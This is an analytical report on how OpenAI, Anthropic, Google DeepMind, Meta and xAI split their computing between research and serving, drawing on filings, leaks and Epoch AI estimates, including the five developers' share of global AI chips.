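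Inference run by partners such as Microsoft belongs in an estimate of total demand for OpenAI's models, but not in an estimate of how OpenAI divides its own compute, because OpenAI can't take chips off Azure customers and give them to its researchers. The case for leaving it out grew stronger in April 2026, when a new agreement ended OpenAI's share of revenue from models hosted by Microsoft. However, leaving it out can distort the trend. When a company switches from Azure to buying directly from OpenAI, the share of OpenAI's compute used for inference rises even if the company sends the same requests.

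### Has the serving share risen?

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute spending | $6.8 billion | about $19 billion | about $50 billion |
| R&D compute | $5.0 billion | $10.6 billion | $29 billion |
| Serving | $1.8 billion | $8.4 billion | $21 billion |
| Serving share | 26% | 44% | 43% |
| Plausible range | 23–35% | 33–52% | 34–47% |

Inference's share of OpenAI's compute spending almost certainly rose between 2024 and 2025, if inference costs did quadruple. R&D compute would have had to grow from $5 billion to $20 billion to keep pace, but OpenAI's entire R&D expense in 2025, including salaries, was $19.2 billion.

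The audited accounts alone are weaker evidence that the share rose. Cost of revenue grew 2.8-fold and R&D expense 2.5-fold, so cost of revenue rose only slightly as a share of the two combined, from 25% in 2024 to 28% in 2025 and 29% in the first quarter of 2026. Both lines include much more than compute, and R&D expense includes a lot of stock-based pay. But this comparison uses the same kind of figure each time, while the 26% and 44% in the table come from different leaks with different definitions. On this evidence, the share could have stayed flat only if R&D compute in 2025 was about $14 billion, including $3.6 billion from clouds other than Microsoft's, which is possible.

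There is therefore perhaps an 85 to 90% chance of a rise, but its size is much less certain. An increase of 18 percentage points, as in the table, would be a major change in how the company spends its money, while one of 5 points would be minor. There is no good evidence of a further rise in 2026, because the central estimates for the two years are only a point apart and each could easily be wrong by five or more.

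Higher prices also explain some of the rise in 2025. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had to buy more expensive capacity at short notice when demand for ChatGPT and for direct access to its models exceeded expectations. If chips for serving cost a quarter more per hour than chips for research, the 44% of spending that went to serving bought only 39% of the chip-hours.

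## Anthropic's compute spending

Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, so outsiders know more about its total compute spending than about OpenAI's. Anthropic spent about $7 billion on compute in 2025 and $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026. How it divided that spending is less certain. Serving probably took around 40% in 2025 and about a third in the first half of 2026, and most of the rest probably went to R&D.

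### The estimate before the filing

Before the filing, the best figures for 2025 were Epoch AI's estimates of $4.1 billion for R&D compute and $2.7 billion for inference, or about 60% and 40% of the $6.8 billion total. The estimates relied on projections that The Information reported in December 2025, and Epoch AI called them "somewhat speculative". The Information described the $4.1 billion as spending on training, so if that figure excluded small experiments, R&D's share of the total was more than 60%.

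### The totals Anthropic disclosed

The prospectus, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is dated 26 October, and an amendment on 2 November added third-quarter results. According to *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, the company planned to sell 801 million shares at $70 to $78 each. At the middle of that range, the sale would pay for about six quarters of compute at the latest rate of spending.

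The figures below come mostly from Sacra's *Anthropic*, a research firm's profile of the company that draws on the filing.

| Period | Revenue, $ billion | Compute and infrastructure, $ billion | Revenue ÷ compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Sep 2025 | 2.55 | 4.38 | 0.58 |
| Q4 2025 | 2.04 | about 2.5 (estimate) | 0.8 |
| Q1 2026 | 4.73 | 3.39 | 1.40 |
| Q2 2026 | 11.56 | 5.56 | 2.08 |
| Q3 2026 | 16.96 | 9.86 | 1.72 |

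The second-quarter expense is calculated from the quarter's revenue and its ratio of 2.08. Subtracting that expense from the first-half total of $8.945 billion gives the first-quarter expense.

The estimate for the last quarter of 2025 assumes that the expense grew by the same percentage every quarter from the start of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, which puts the 2025 total at $6.9 billion. The total would be $6.3 billion if fourth-quarter spending only matched the third quarter's, and $7.8 billion if it already matched that of the first quarter of 2026. The earlier estimate of $6.8 billion was therefore about right, or at most about $1 billion too low.

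The forecast of Anthropic's losses was much less accurate. The December projections put the 2025 loss at $5.2 billion before interest, tax and depreciation. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) reported an operating loss of more than $8 billion. Adding that to revenue gives total costs of at least $12.6 billion, compared with Epoch AI's $9.7 billion. Even the top of the range for compute spending would explain only about $1 billion of the difference. The rest is probably depreciation, stock awards and other items that company projections often leave out. Compute was therefore closer to 55% of Anthropic's costs in 2025 than to the 70% that the earlier figures implied, and it was also about 55% in the first nine months of 2026.

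Anthropic's net loss of $104 billion for those nine months is a poor measure of its compute spending, because about $94 billion of the loss came from changes in the value of convertible notes and other financing instruments.

### How the first-half bill divides

The total for the first half of 2026 is Anthropic's own figure, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the same number. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) cites the prospectus for the split, with most of the money going to R&D and an estimated "less than a third" to serving Claude customers. The article's summary doesn't specify who made that estimate or how, so it deserves less confidence than the total. The two shares need not add up to 100%, because some compute falls into neither category, such as Claude use by staff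 outside research.

Downing's estimate can be checked against other published figures. R&D World puts Anthropic's R&D spending for the half at $9.74 billion, which is more than the entire compute bill, so it must include a lot of other costs, mainly pay. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) gives personnel costs of $1.857 billion for the second quarter. If the first quarter's were no higher, pay for the half was at most $3.7 billion. Even if every employee worked in R&D, at least $6.0 billion of R&D spending went on something other than pay. If all of that was compute, R&D accounted for at least 67% of the compute bill and serving for at most 33%. Downing's figure is so close to this that it may come from a similar subtraction, but that is a guess.

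The estimate's weak point is its assumption that R&D spending consists only of pay and compute. Anthropic's total costs for the half-year were about $17.0 billion, of which compute and pay account for at most $12.7 billion. The other $4.3 billion or more probably includes marketing, commissions to cloud partners, training data and outside contractors, and some of it must be R&D. If R&D accounted for half of this remainder and two-thirds of pay, R&D compute would be $5.1 billion, or 57% of compute spending, and serving could account for up to 43%. Serving could exceed 50% only if about two-thirds of the remainder were R&D.

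That is possible but unlikely, especially since Downing cites the prospectus itself for the claim that most compute went to R&D. This claim is perhaps 90% likely to be right, and there is perhaps a 65 to 70% chance that serving took less than a third.

A serving share that low would be well under OpenAI's, which was probably a little over 40%. Free users may explain part of the difference. OpenAI serves about 1.1 billion people who don't pay, while Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and developers. Usage-based charges made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so Anthropic probably runs less unpaid inference.

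Anthropic also had a reason to expand research even while demand from customers was soaring. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress depends on research labour, by people or AI, and on the compute available to test ideas:

- software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

If AI tools double the amount of research labour, an extra chip adds 46% more progress than before (2^0.55 ≈ 1.46), because researchers have more ideas to test. The value of an extra chip returns to its old level only once R&D compute has also doubled. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's research had sped up over the past year and that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli puts AI's share below 50% after accounting for the extra compute that the company had reason to buy. This argument rests on incentives, so it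 is weaker evidence than the accounts of how compute spending is divided.

Financial accounts also show only roughly how chips are used. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three things that would help the public follow AI development. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the company's estimates that safety work used about 6% of its AI R&D compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, and research done by AI used about 12%. Both are shares of R&D compute, so they don't help to work out how much compute went to serving.

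*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) calls for AI companies to publish their compute use regularly and have an independent auditor check it. Its hypothetical disclosure lists idle chips (7%) and the classifiers that screen a model's use for safety (4%) separately. A company that divides its compute spending only between R&D and serving has to assign these items to those two categories. If they were as large at Anthropic, how it assigned them could change its serving share by 11 percentage points.

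### Revenue per dollar of compute is not a gross margin

Anthropic tracks how much revenue it earns for each dollar of compute, and according to Forlini, the prospectus describes raising that ratio as a goal. The ratio was 2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. It includes all compute, even research for future models, while a gross margin includes only the cost of what the company sold, so a ratio of 2.08 does not imply a gross margin of 52%. If Anthropic doubled its experiments, the ratio would fall even if the cost of serving each customer stayed the same.

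The margin therefore depends on the serving share, which can't be calculated from the ratio. The table gives the margin for a range of serving shares, counting compute as the only cost of serving.

| Serving share of compute | Margin, Q2 2026 | Margin, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 88% | 85% |
| 33% | 84% | 81% |
| 50% | 76% | 71% |
| 75% | 64% | 56% |
| 100% | 52% | 42% |

True gross margins would be somewhat lower, because cost of revenue also includes things like payment fees and support.

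PitchBook (2026), a private-markets research company, seems to have mixed up the two measures. In June, before the filing, it used compute data to estimate Anthropic's second-quarter gross margin at about 44%. That margin would require a cost of revenue of $6.5 billion, but Anthropic's total compute bill for the quarter was less than $5.6 billion. PitchBook probably subtracted all forecast compute spending from revenue, using a forecast that was too high.

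By the same reasoning, serving became much cheaper relative to revenue. In 2025, when the margin was 40%, serving cost about 60 cents per dollar of revenue. At that rate, cost of revenue in the first half of 2026 would have been $9.8 billion, again more than Anthropic spent on all its compute. If serving took less than a third of compute spending in that period, it cost less than 18 cents per dollar of revenue.

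Several changes could have contributed to this threefold improvement in about a year. Sacra mentions more efficient models, better use of chips, and caching, which saves a model from processing the same input again. Customers may also have moved to more expensive models such as Fable 5.1, which costs $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, two and a half times as much as Opus 5.5. Some of the improvement may not be real, since the 60 cents may include costs other than compute.

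### What short-term compute did to the third quarter

Between the second and third quarters, revenue grew by 47% and compute expense by 78%, so compute expense rose from 48% of revenue to 58%.

Anthropic blames this mainly on the compute it bought at short notice. According to Dina, the amended filing lists $5.0 billion in purchases under short-term commitments for the quarter, about half of the bill. Anthropic says this compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. It usually has to sign those contracts well before it needs the chips, and in early 2026 demand grew faster than almost anyone would have planned for. Second-quarter revenue was almost two and a half times first-quarter revenue.

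Dina doesn't give the size of the premium, but it would have to be 52% to explain the whole fall. For the third quarter's ratio to have stayed at 2.08, compute would have had to cost $8.15 billion, $1.71 billion less than it did. The $5.0 billion of short-term compute would then have cost $3.29 billion under long-term contracts. With a premium of 25%, long-term prices would have saved only $1 billion and raised the ratio to 1.91, reversing about half the fall.

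Price cuts also lowered the ratio. Anthropic estimated that the cuts reduced revenue by about $600 million from the second quarter to the third. Adding that back raises the ratio from 1.72 to 1.78 and lowers the premium needed to explain the rest of the fall to 40%. This estimate is rough, because the second quarter probably included some short-term compute too and lower prices encourage customers to use more. But a premium of 40 to 50% is plausible for chips rented at short notice in a tight market, so Anthropic's explanation could account for most of the fall.

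Compute purchases may also have grown faster than revenue because Anthropic was expanding its research. The accounts don't distinguish this from the effect of higher prices, so the first-half split may not hold for the third quarter. If serving took a third of compute spending in the second quarter and its cost then grew in line with revenue, its share would have fallen to about 28% in the third. If all the additional spending went on serving, its share would have risen to 62%. The true share is probably much closer to 28%, because a 62% share would mean that serving costs more than tripled while revenue grew by half.

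At a 50% premium, short-term compute made up half of the bill but only about 41% of the quarter's capacity. If Anthropic used those chips mainly to serve customers, serving accounted for a smaller share of chip-hours than of spending.

Anthropic's weaker margins may be temporary. Dina reports that the company plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper capacity as the data centres in its Anthropic Direct programme open. TechCrunch, which Dina cites, linked the decline to deals with smaller cloud providers such as Britain's Nscale and thought it was more likely to be brief than lasting. Other costs are already shrinking relative to revenue. Compute's share of revenue rose by ten percentage points, but Anthropic's operating margin, excluding stock awards and charitable donations, fell by only four, from 19% to 15%.

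### Growth compared with OpenAI

Anthropic's compute spending is growing by about 4x a year, compared with 3x for OpenAI, according to Josh You's analysis for Epoch AI, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. That is about a 90-fold increase in a little over three years, or slightly more than 4x a year.

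The growth was uneven, and Anthropic gained on OpenAI only in 2026.

| Compute spending, $ billion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic as share of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.5 | 6.8 | 37% |
| 2025 | about 6.9 | about 19 | 36% |
| 2026, expected | at least 28.7 | about 50 | at least 57% |

The 2024 figures are Epoch AI's estimates. Anthropic's 2026 figure assumes that the company will spend at least as much in the fourth quarter as in the third. By these figures, Anthropic's spending grew almost sixfold in 2024, less than threefold in 2025 and more than fourfold in 2026, while OpenAI's grew a little under threefold in each of the last two years. Anthropic's growth averaged about 4x a year, but it varied too much for that average to describe any single year well.

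Revenue explains much of the acceleration. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) compares run rates, which extrapolate recent revenue to a full year. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026. OpenAI's rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was 13 times what it was in the same months of 2025, while its compute expense was 4.3 times as high. As a result, its operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash over those nine months, after using $2 billion a year earlier. OpenAI still spends more on compute than it earns. With expected revenue of $35 billion in 2026, it will earn about 70 cents in revenue for each dollar it spends on compute, much the same as in 2025.

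It's harder to tell how much faster Anthropic's stock of chips is growing. At $1.95 per hour, the price Epoch AI assumed for late 2024, the third-quarter bill would cover renting an average of about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, 11 times Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2024. At $3 per hour, it would cover only 1.5 million, or seven times that estimate. The average price was probably in between, because Anthropic paid extra for half of its compute but also uses Google's and Amazon's chips, which can be cheaper than Nvidia's. Some of the bill is for infrastructure other than chips, so both chip counts are a little high.

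## Frontier AI's share of computing at Google, Meta, SpaceX and the cloud companies

Almost all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic rent goes to making or running their own models, so their cloud bills are a reasonable starting point for estimating their spending on AI. Google, Meta and SpaceX own huge numbers of chips, and they also use them to rank adverts and sort social media feeds, or rent them to outside customers. An analyst must therefore estimate Google DeepMind's share of Google's compute before splitting that share between R&D and serving.

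Most of the uncertainty comes from estimating how much of a company's computing goes to its frontier AI lab. Epoch AI can use chip makers' sales to estimate how many chips Google and Meta own, to within about 25%. Its ranges for the lab's share are much wider, from about a third to two-thirds at Google and from about a third to four-fifths at Meta.

| End of 2025, million H100-equivalents | Google | Meta |
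|---|---|---|
| Chips owned | 4.98 | 2.31 |
| Chips in operation | 3.42 | 1.72 |
| Frontier lab's share of those | 46% | 52% |
| Frontier lab's compute | 1.58 | 1.00 |
| 90% range | 1.01–2.55 | 0.61–1.64 |

The second row is smaller than the first because some chips were still in storage or awaiting installation. Meta's total includes about 90,000 H100-equivalents rented from other companies.

### Google: half to Cloud, and then what?

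Google probably owns more AI compute than any other company. About three-quarters of it comes from TPUs, which Google designs, and the rest from Nvidia chips. Google's cloud business took about half of the company's machine-learning compute in 2025, according to finance chief Anat Ashkenazi, and was due to take slightly more in 2026.

Some of the Cloud half still counts as DeepMind's. Cloud rents chips to outside customers, including Anthropic, but it also sells businesses access to Gemini, DeepMind's main family of models. The other half covers DeepMind's research and training, the Gemini chatbot for consumers, the AI summaries in Google Search, and older uses of machine learning such as choosing adverts. Because the halves are about equal, DeepMind's share of the whole is the average of its shares of each:

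- DeepMind's share ≈ ½ × (share of Cloud compute + share of internal compute)

Epoch AI's central guesses are 35% of Cloud and 57% of internal compute, which average 46%.

The 35% figure is based on a comparison with competitors. Google's Cloud half had roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents in operation. Google sells less AI to businesses than Anthropic or OpenAI does, and Anthropic probably had under 1 million H100-equivalents for all its serving, so Gemini's business customers are unlikely to have used more than 1 million. The limit could be as low as about 480,000, or 28% of the Cloud half, if Anthropic devoted about 40% of its 1.19 million H100-equivalents to serving, in line with its spending. Gemini may need more chips per dollar of sales if it is cheaper than Claude, but 35% still looks high.

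The 57% figure is harder to justify. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on what it calls "Alphabet-level activities", mostly shared AI research and development. That is close to OpenAI's $19.2 billion R&D expense. If half of Alphabet's $16.8 billion paid for compute at $1 per H100-equivalent hour, roughly what Google's own chips cost it, DeepMind had nearly 1 million H100-equivalents for R&D alone. That would be 56% of the internal half, not counting the compute used to answer consumers' questions in Gemini. But the $16.8 billion also includes legal costs and philanthropy, and nobody outside Alphabet knows how much of it went on compute.

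SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, put DeepMind's share even higher, estimating that its training took about 40% of all Google's compute. This is hard to reconcile with Ashkenazi's statement, because it would leave about a tenth of the company's compute for consumer Gemini, search, advertising, maps, translation and everything else outside Cloud. Google's advertising business is about as large as Meta's, where ranking systems use roughly half of the AI chips.

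DeepMind would have more than half of Google's compute only if its share of the Cloud half were larger than everyone else's share of the internal half. The central guesses for those shares are 35% and 43%. The range of 32 to 67% for DeepMind's overall share implies about a one in three chance that it exceeded half. The tighter limit on business use of Gemini lowers that chance to perhaps one in four.

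DeepMind therefore had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The central estimate of 1.58 million is slightly below OpenAI's 1.74 million, even though Google owned almost three times as much computing as OpenAI rented. The estimate for the end of 2024 is 420,000, but it depends on an even rougher guess about DeepMind's share of Google's computing.

These estimates also give a loose upper limit on R&D's share of DeepMind's compute. At the central values, serving Gemini to businesses used about 0.6 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of DeepMind's compute, which leaves at most 62% for R&D. The chatbot and the search summaries also ran on that remainder, so R&D's share was probably nearer half.

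### Meta: feeds and adverts against frontier AI

Meta's largest competing use of computing is recommender systems, the models that choose which posts, videos and adverts each person sees. Some are now large transformers that Meta trains on thousands of GPUs. The systems support an advertising business that brings in more than $200 billion a year, and Meta credits them with much of a 5% rise in time spent on Facebook and a 30% rise in time spent on Instagram videos. An extra chip for recommendations can therefore earn back its cost quickly, unlike most of Meta's spending on frontier models.

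In early 2025, Meta said that most of that year's capital spending would go to its "core business" rather than generative AI. Frontier AI could still have received more than half of the AI chips, because the core business includes spending unrelated to AI. Suppose 70% of capital spending went to AI and 51% went to the core business. The core business's share would include the 30% that wasn't for AI, leaving 21% for recommender systems. Frontier AI would then have received 49% of capital spending, or 70% of all the spending on AI.

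Even the better evidence on how Meta divides its compute is thin. In mid-2025, analysts speaking on a podcast estimated that 50 to 60% of Meta's GPUs went to recommender systems. SemiAnalysis attributed about half of the compute Meta added that year to Meta Superintelligence Labs, its frontier AI division. Epoch AI estimates the lab's share of Meta's compute at 33 to 80%, a range it admits is rather "vibe-sy".

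Frontier AI's share of Meta's computing probably rose later in 2025. Meta spent heavily on hiring researchers, including a $15 billion deal to bring in the head of the data company Scale AI, and Mark Zuckerberg promised the new lab "industry-leading levels of compute". He also promised the most compute per researcher, but the total can't be estimated from that because Meta hasn't said whom it counts as a researcher or whether the promise covers large training runs.

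Meta's cloud contracts are firmer evidence of a shift. Its deals with Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius that journalists reported in 2025 total $7 billion to $8 billion a year if the Oracle contract lasts six years. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $1.34 per H100-equivalent hour, that would rent about 640,000 H100-equivalents. If all of them had been running at the end of 2025 and had gone to Meta's frontier lab, the lab's share of the company's compute would have been about 65% instead of 52%.

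Hardly any were running by then. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips, had revenue of about $2 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Only two customers each accounted for more than 10% of that revenue, and they were almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta must so have paid CoreWeave less than $200 million that quarter, about a third of the rate its contract will eventually reach. The shift towards frontier AI would show up mainly in 2026, and Meta may offset some of it by renting out its own chips.

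### xAI before the rentals

xAI is the easiest of the three to measure, because nearly all its compute was in two data centres near Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, and it had no outside customers for them until May 2026. At the end of 2025, the two sites had about 554,000 H100-equivalents. Adding rented and smaller sites brings the total to between 615,000 and 635,000, up from 203,000 a year earlier. The total could be a little higher. The prospectus that SpaceX filed in May lists 0.8 gigawatts of compute for 2025 and 1 gigawatt for March 2026, so part of Colossus 2's second phase may already have been running in December.

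SpaceX reports xAI and the social network X as one segment, originally called AI and now "Super Intelligence". The segment's capital spending rose from $5.6 billion in 2024 to $12.7 billion in 2025. In 2026, its capital spending was $7.7 billion in the first quarter, $15.8 billion in the second and, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026), $16.4 billion in the third. The nine-month total of about $40 billion is more than double that of the previous three years combined.

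Capital spending doesn't show what the chips were used for, but SpaceX's expenses give some idea. The company spent $8.6 billion on R&D in 2025, including about $3.0 billion on rockets and $0.6 billion on its Starlink satellite internet business. Subtracting those leaves $5.1 billion for AI, up from $1.2 billion in 2024. The same method gives an AI cost of revenue of about $2.2 billion, but much of that paid for running X.

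Spending on "infrastructure and cloud computing" rose by $1.44 billion within R&D and by only $0.41 billion within cost of revenue, so R&D accounted for 78% of the increase. Depreciation on GPUs also rose by $1.67 billion, but the filing doesn't divide that between R&D and cost of revenue. If the split was similar, R&D accounted for roughly three-quarters or more of xAI's compute spending in 2025, a much larger share than at OpenAI. That fits a company with plenty of chips and relatively few people using its model, Grok. In March 2026, Grok's features, including those inside X, had about 117 million monthly users.

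### The decision to rent out Colossus

In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, until May 2029, with a lower rate for the first two months. The payments would total nearly $45 billion (Bloomberg, 2026), but either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice. This is probably why SiliconANGLE (2026) reports only $14.1 billion of contracted sales from all the cloud agreements SpaceX signed that quarter.

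Anthropic's deal with SpaceX is large relative to its past spending on compute. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports from a draft of Anthropic's prospectus that the company spent $7.3 billion on compute in all of 2025, slightly more than the previous section's estimate of $6.9 billion. A full quarter's rent to SpaceX is $3.75 billion, or 38% of Anthropic's compute expense for the third quarter of 2026. Given the notice period, that rent may be most of the $5.0 billion that Anthropic lists under short-term commitments, though this is a guess.

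The $15 billion a year that Anthropic is paying looks high if it covers only Colossus 1, which has about 280,000 H100-equivalents. That would be $6.10 per hour for each one, while Google agreed to pay SpaceX about $4.50. At Google's rate, $15 billion a year would rent about 380,000, which would mean that Anthropic also has around 100,000 at Colossus 2.

SpaceX has clear financial reasons to rent computing capacity to Anthropic. Its AI segment lost $6.4 billion in 2025, and it spent $18.8 billion on AI capital projects from 2023 to 2025. One year's rent from Anthropic would cover 80% of that capital spending. SpaceX's prospectus describes the deal as a way to earn money from "unused compute capacity" while keeping the option to take it back for the company's own projects. In the third quarter of 2026, the AI segment's revenue nearly tripled from the previous quarter to $7.56 billion, and SpaceX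 made its first operating profit as a public company (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*).

The rental also shifted Colossus, a data centre xAI had built largely to train Grok, to serving Claude's customers. Tom Brown, Anthropic's compute chief, wrote that the company would use Colossus for inference, according to *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026). SpaceX kept training its next model, Grok 5, on the newer chips at Colossus 2.

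SpaceX then rented out more computing capacity through its $920-million-a-month contract with Google and agreements signed in July worth $6.7 billion over six months. Together with Anthropic's rent, these contracts come to about $3.3 billion a month. At $4.50 an hour per H100-equivalent, that would pay for about 1 million H100-equivalents, roughly half of the 2.1 million that Epoch AI's forecast implies for the two sites in early 2027. If the July customers are paying more per hour, the rented share is smaller.

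On SpaceX's August earnings call, an analyst asked how much of the new capacity the company would have to reserve for Grok (SpaceX, 2026). Elon Musk expected "maybe 10%" to go to training it, and said this share would fall over time as more compute went to inference and outside customers. He offered the figure for analysts' financial models, not as a measurement. The amount of compute used to train Grok may not fall with its share, because Musk expects SpaceX to have closer to 10 gigawatts than 5 by the end of 2027. If it had 8 gigawatts, a tenth would be 0.8 gigawatts, as much as the company had for all purposes in 2025.

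It is unclear whether SpaceX will ever want the rented chips back. Its finance chief, Bret Johnsen, said on the same call that new spending on compute was paying for itself in less than a year. At that rate, SpaceX gives up a lot of rent on every chip it uses to train Grok.

### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft and Amazon divide their chips among cloud customers, their own AI assistants and the teams that build their own models. Epoch AI considers those teams' work less mature than Google's or Meta's but says it doesn't know how much compute they have. They could have a lot, given the size of the two companies. The companies' dealings with other firms provide more information about the computing used for cloud customers and AI assistants.

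Anthropic uses a large share of the Trainium chips that Amazon designs. Amazon had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026, which would draw about 1.2 gigawatts. Anthropic had an estimated 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. If half of that was Trainium2, Anthropic was using about 58% of Amazon's supply of the chips. The largest site, in Indiana, had about 700,000 of them, apparently all or nearly all for Anthropic. These figures don't cover Amazon's Nvidia chips, which a wider range of customers can use without rewriting their software.

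Microsoft has needed so much capacity that it rents some from other companies. It was almost certainly the customer that provided 72% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025 and 45% in the first quarter of 2026. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own customers. At the upper estimate, 25% of OpenAI's capacity, this would take about 440,000 H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI's total at the end of 2024.

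According to Parekh, Anthropic says in its draft prospectus that it sought more capacity than its big cloud partners were willing to provide, and that it believes they increasingly see it as a competitor. Anthropic isn't a neutral source, because it has an interest in explaining to investors why it is paying for newer and riskier suppliers. But its account is plausible, since the cloud companies sell their own AI products and could use the same scarce chips for those.

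Existing contracts limit how much computing the cloud companies can keep for themselves. Anthropic has committed to pay Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion, mostly under contracts it can't cancel, whether or not it uses the capacity. A cloud company that has sold its capacity years ahead can't easily reassign the chips to its own researchers for a promising experiment. The chips Google rents to Anthropic help train and run Claude, a direct rival to Google's Gemini.

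### The five developers' share of the world's compute

Epoch AI's estimates for the five best-supplied developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

| H100-equivalents | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% range, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1,743,000 | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 million |
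| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 0.55–0.70 million |
| Total | 1.5 million | 6.1 million | |

Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by then, but not all of them were running. A chip maker usually records a sale on delivery, sometimes to a company that still has to build the chip into a server. The server then has to reach a data centre with enough power and cooling. CoreWeave said in 2025 that installation took about three months, and later said it had cut this to weeks. Faults can make the wait much longer. In early 2025, overheating racks delayed many of Nvidia's new GB200 systems for months.

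Because sales were growing so fast, even a short lag between a chip's sale and its operation makes a big difference. With a lag of one quarter, the chips operating at the end of 2025 were those sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100-equivalents, but with a lag of two quarters there were only 12 million. A longer lag also reduces the estimates for Google and Meta, which start from the chips those companies bought. It hardly affects the estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI, which are based mainly on power use and known data centres. The table below adjusts for the lag.

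| Lag between sale and operation | World, million | Five developers, million | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 7.1 | 36% |
| One quarter | 16 | 6.1 | 38% |
| Two quarters | 12 | 5.6 | 47% |

The longer lag does not put the five developers above half. Dividing 6.1 million by 12 million gives 51%, but that figure omits the adjustment.

Applying the average lag to every chip also underestimates how many are running when waiting times vary, and so overstates the five developers' share. If a third of chips start running immediately and the rest wait a year, the average lag is eight months. With cumulative world sales tripling over 2025, about 11 million H100-equivalents would then have been running at the end of the year, compared with 9.6 million if every chip had waited eight months.

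The five estimates could also all be too low. If their errors are independent, the combined total could plausibly reach about 7.5 million, which is 47% of the world's compute assuming a one-quarter lag. The share would pass half only if the developers had more compute than expected and installation was slow. There is perhaps an 85 to 90% chance that the share was under half. Counting the cloud companies' own inference on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models would add at most five percentage points, which matters only if the lag was close to two quarters.

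The five developers' share of the world's compute was rising. Their compute grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world's tripled, so they probably had around 27% at the end of 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic were still growing faster than the world's supply in 2026, which they can't do indefinitely. Renting Colossus to Anthropic doesn't change the combined share, because it moves chips from one of the five to another.

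That leaves about 10 million H100-equivalents in other uses at the end of 2025, assuming a one-quarter lag. Meta's recommender systems used about 0.8 million. Google used or rented out about 1.8 million beyond DeepMind's share, but up to 0.65 million of those may be chips that Anthropic rented, which are already included in the table. These uses at Google and Meta account for only 2.0 to 2.7 million of the 10 million.

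The other 7 to 8 million H100-equivalents are much harder to trace. Epoch AI doesn't attempt a full breakdown but names the likely users. Smaller developers train their own language models, and many companies run open-weight models, which anyone can download. Other chips are used to generate images, video and speech, or for biology, robotics and recommendations at companies other than Google and Meta. This remainder also includes Microsoft's and Amazon's own AI work. If their model teams together had 1 million H100-equivalents, adding them to the five developers would raise the frontier share from 38% to about 45%. Some of the chips were probably idle, since these estimates count every chip that is ready for use.

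## Inside research and development: final runs, post-training and experiments

Most R&D compute goes to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models rather than to the final training runs of released models. Final runs took about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, and the estimates for Z.ai and MiniMax are 12% and 23%. Within final runs, post-training has grown from about 1% of the compute to a substantial share, though outsiders don't know how large that share is at the leading companies.

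### How experiments add up

Outsiders can estimate the cost of final pretraining from a model's size and data. Post-training, experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models leave fewer traces.

Experiments can together use more compute than a final run, even if each one is small. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on a reasoning model, explains how the team tests changes to a model's design. Changes that help a small model often help a large one less, so the team tests a change on a "ladder" of models of increasing size, each trained on the same number of tokens per active parameter. It then compares the results with those from the same ladder built with the current design. If the change helps, it becomes part of the baseline for later tests.

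The models in the ladder range from 365 million to 35.6 billion active parameters. At 150 tokens per parameter, the middle of the range for most design tests, training the six smallest takes about 5.7 × 10²² operations. The final model has 34.7 billion active parameters and was trained on 33.55 trillion tokens, which took about 7.0 × 10²⁴ operations. A test using the six smallest models therefore takes less than 1% of the final run's compute, and about 120 such tests would equal it. Including the next larger model, with 21.7 billion parameters, adds 6% of the final run's compute to each test.

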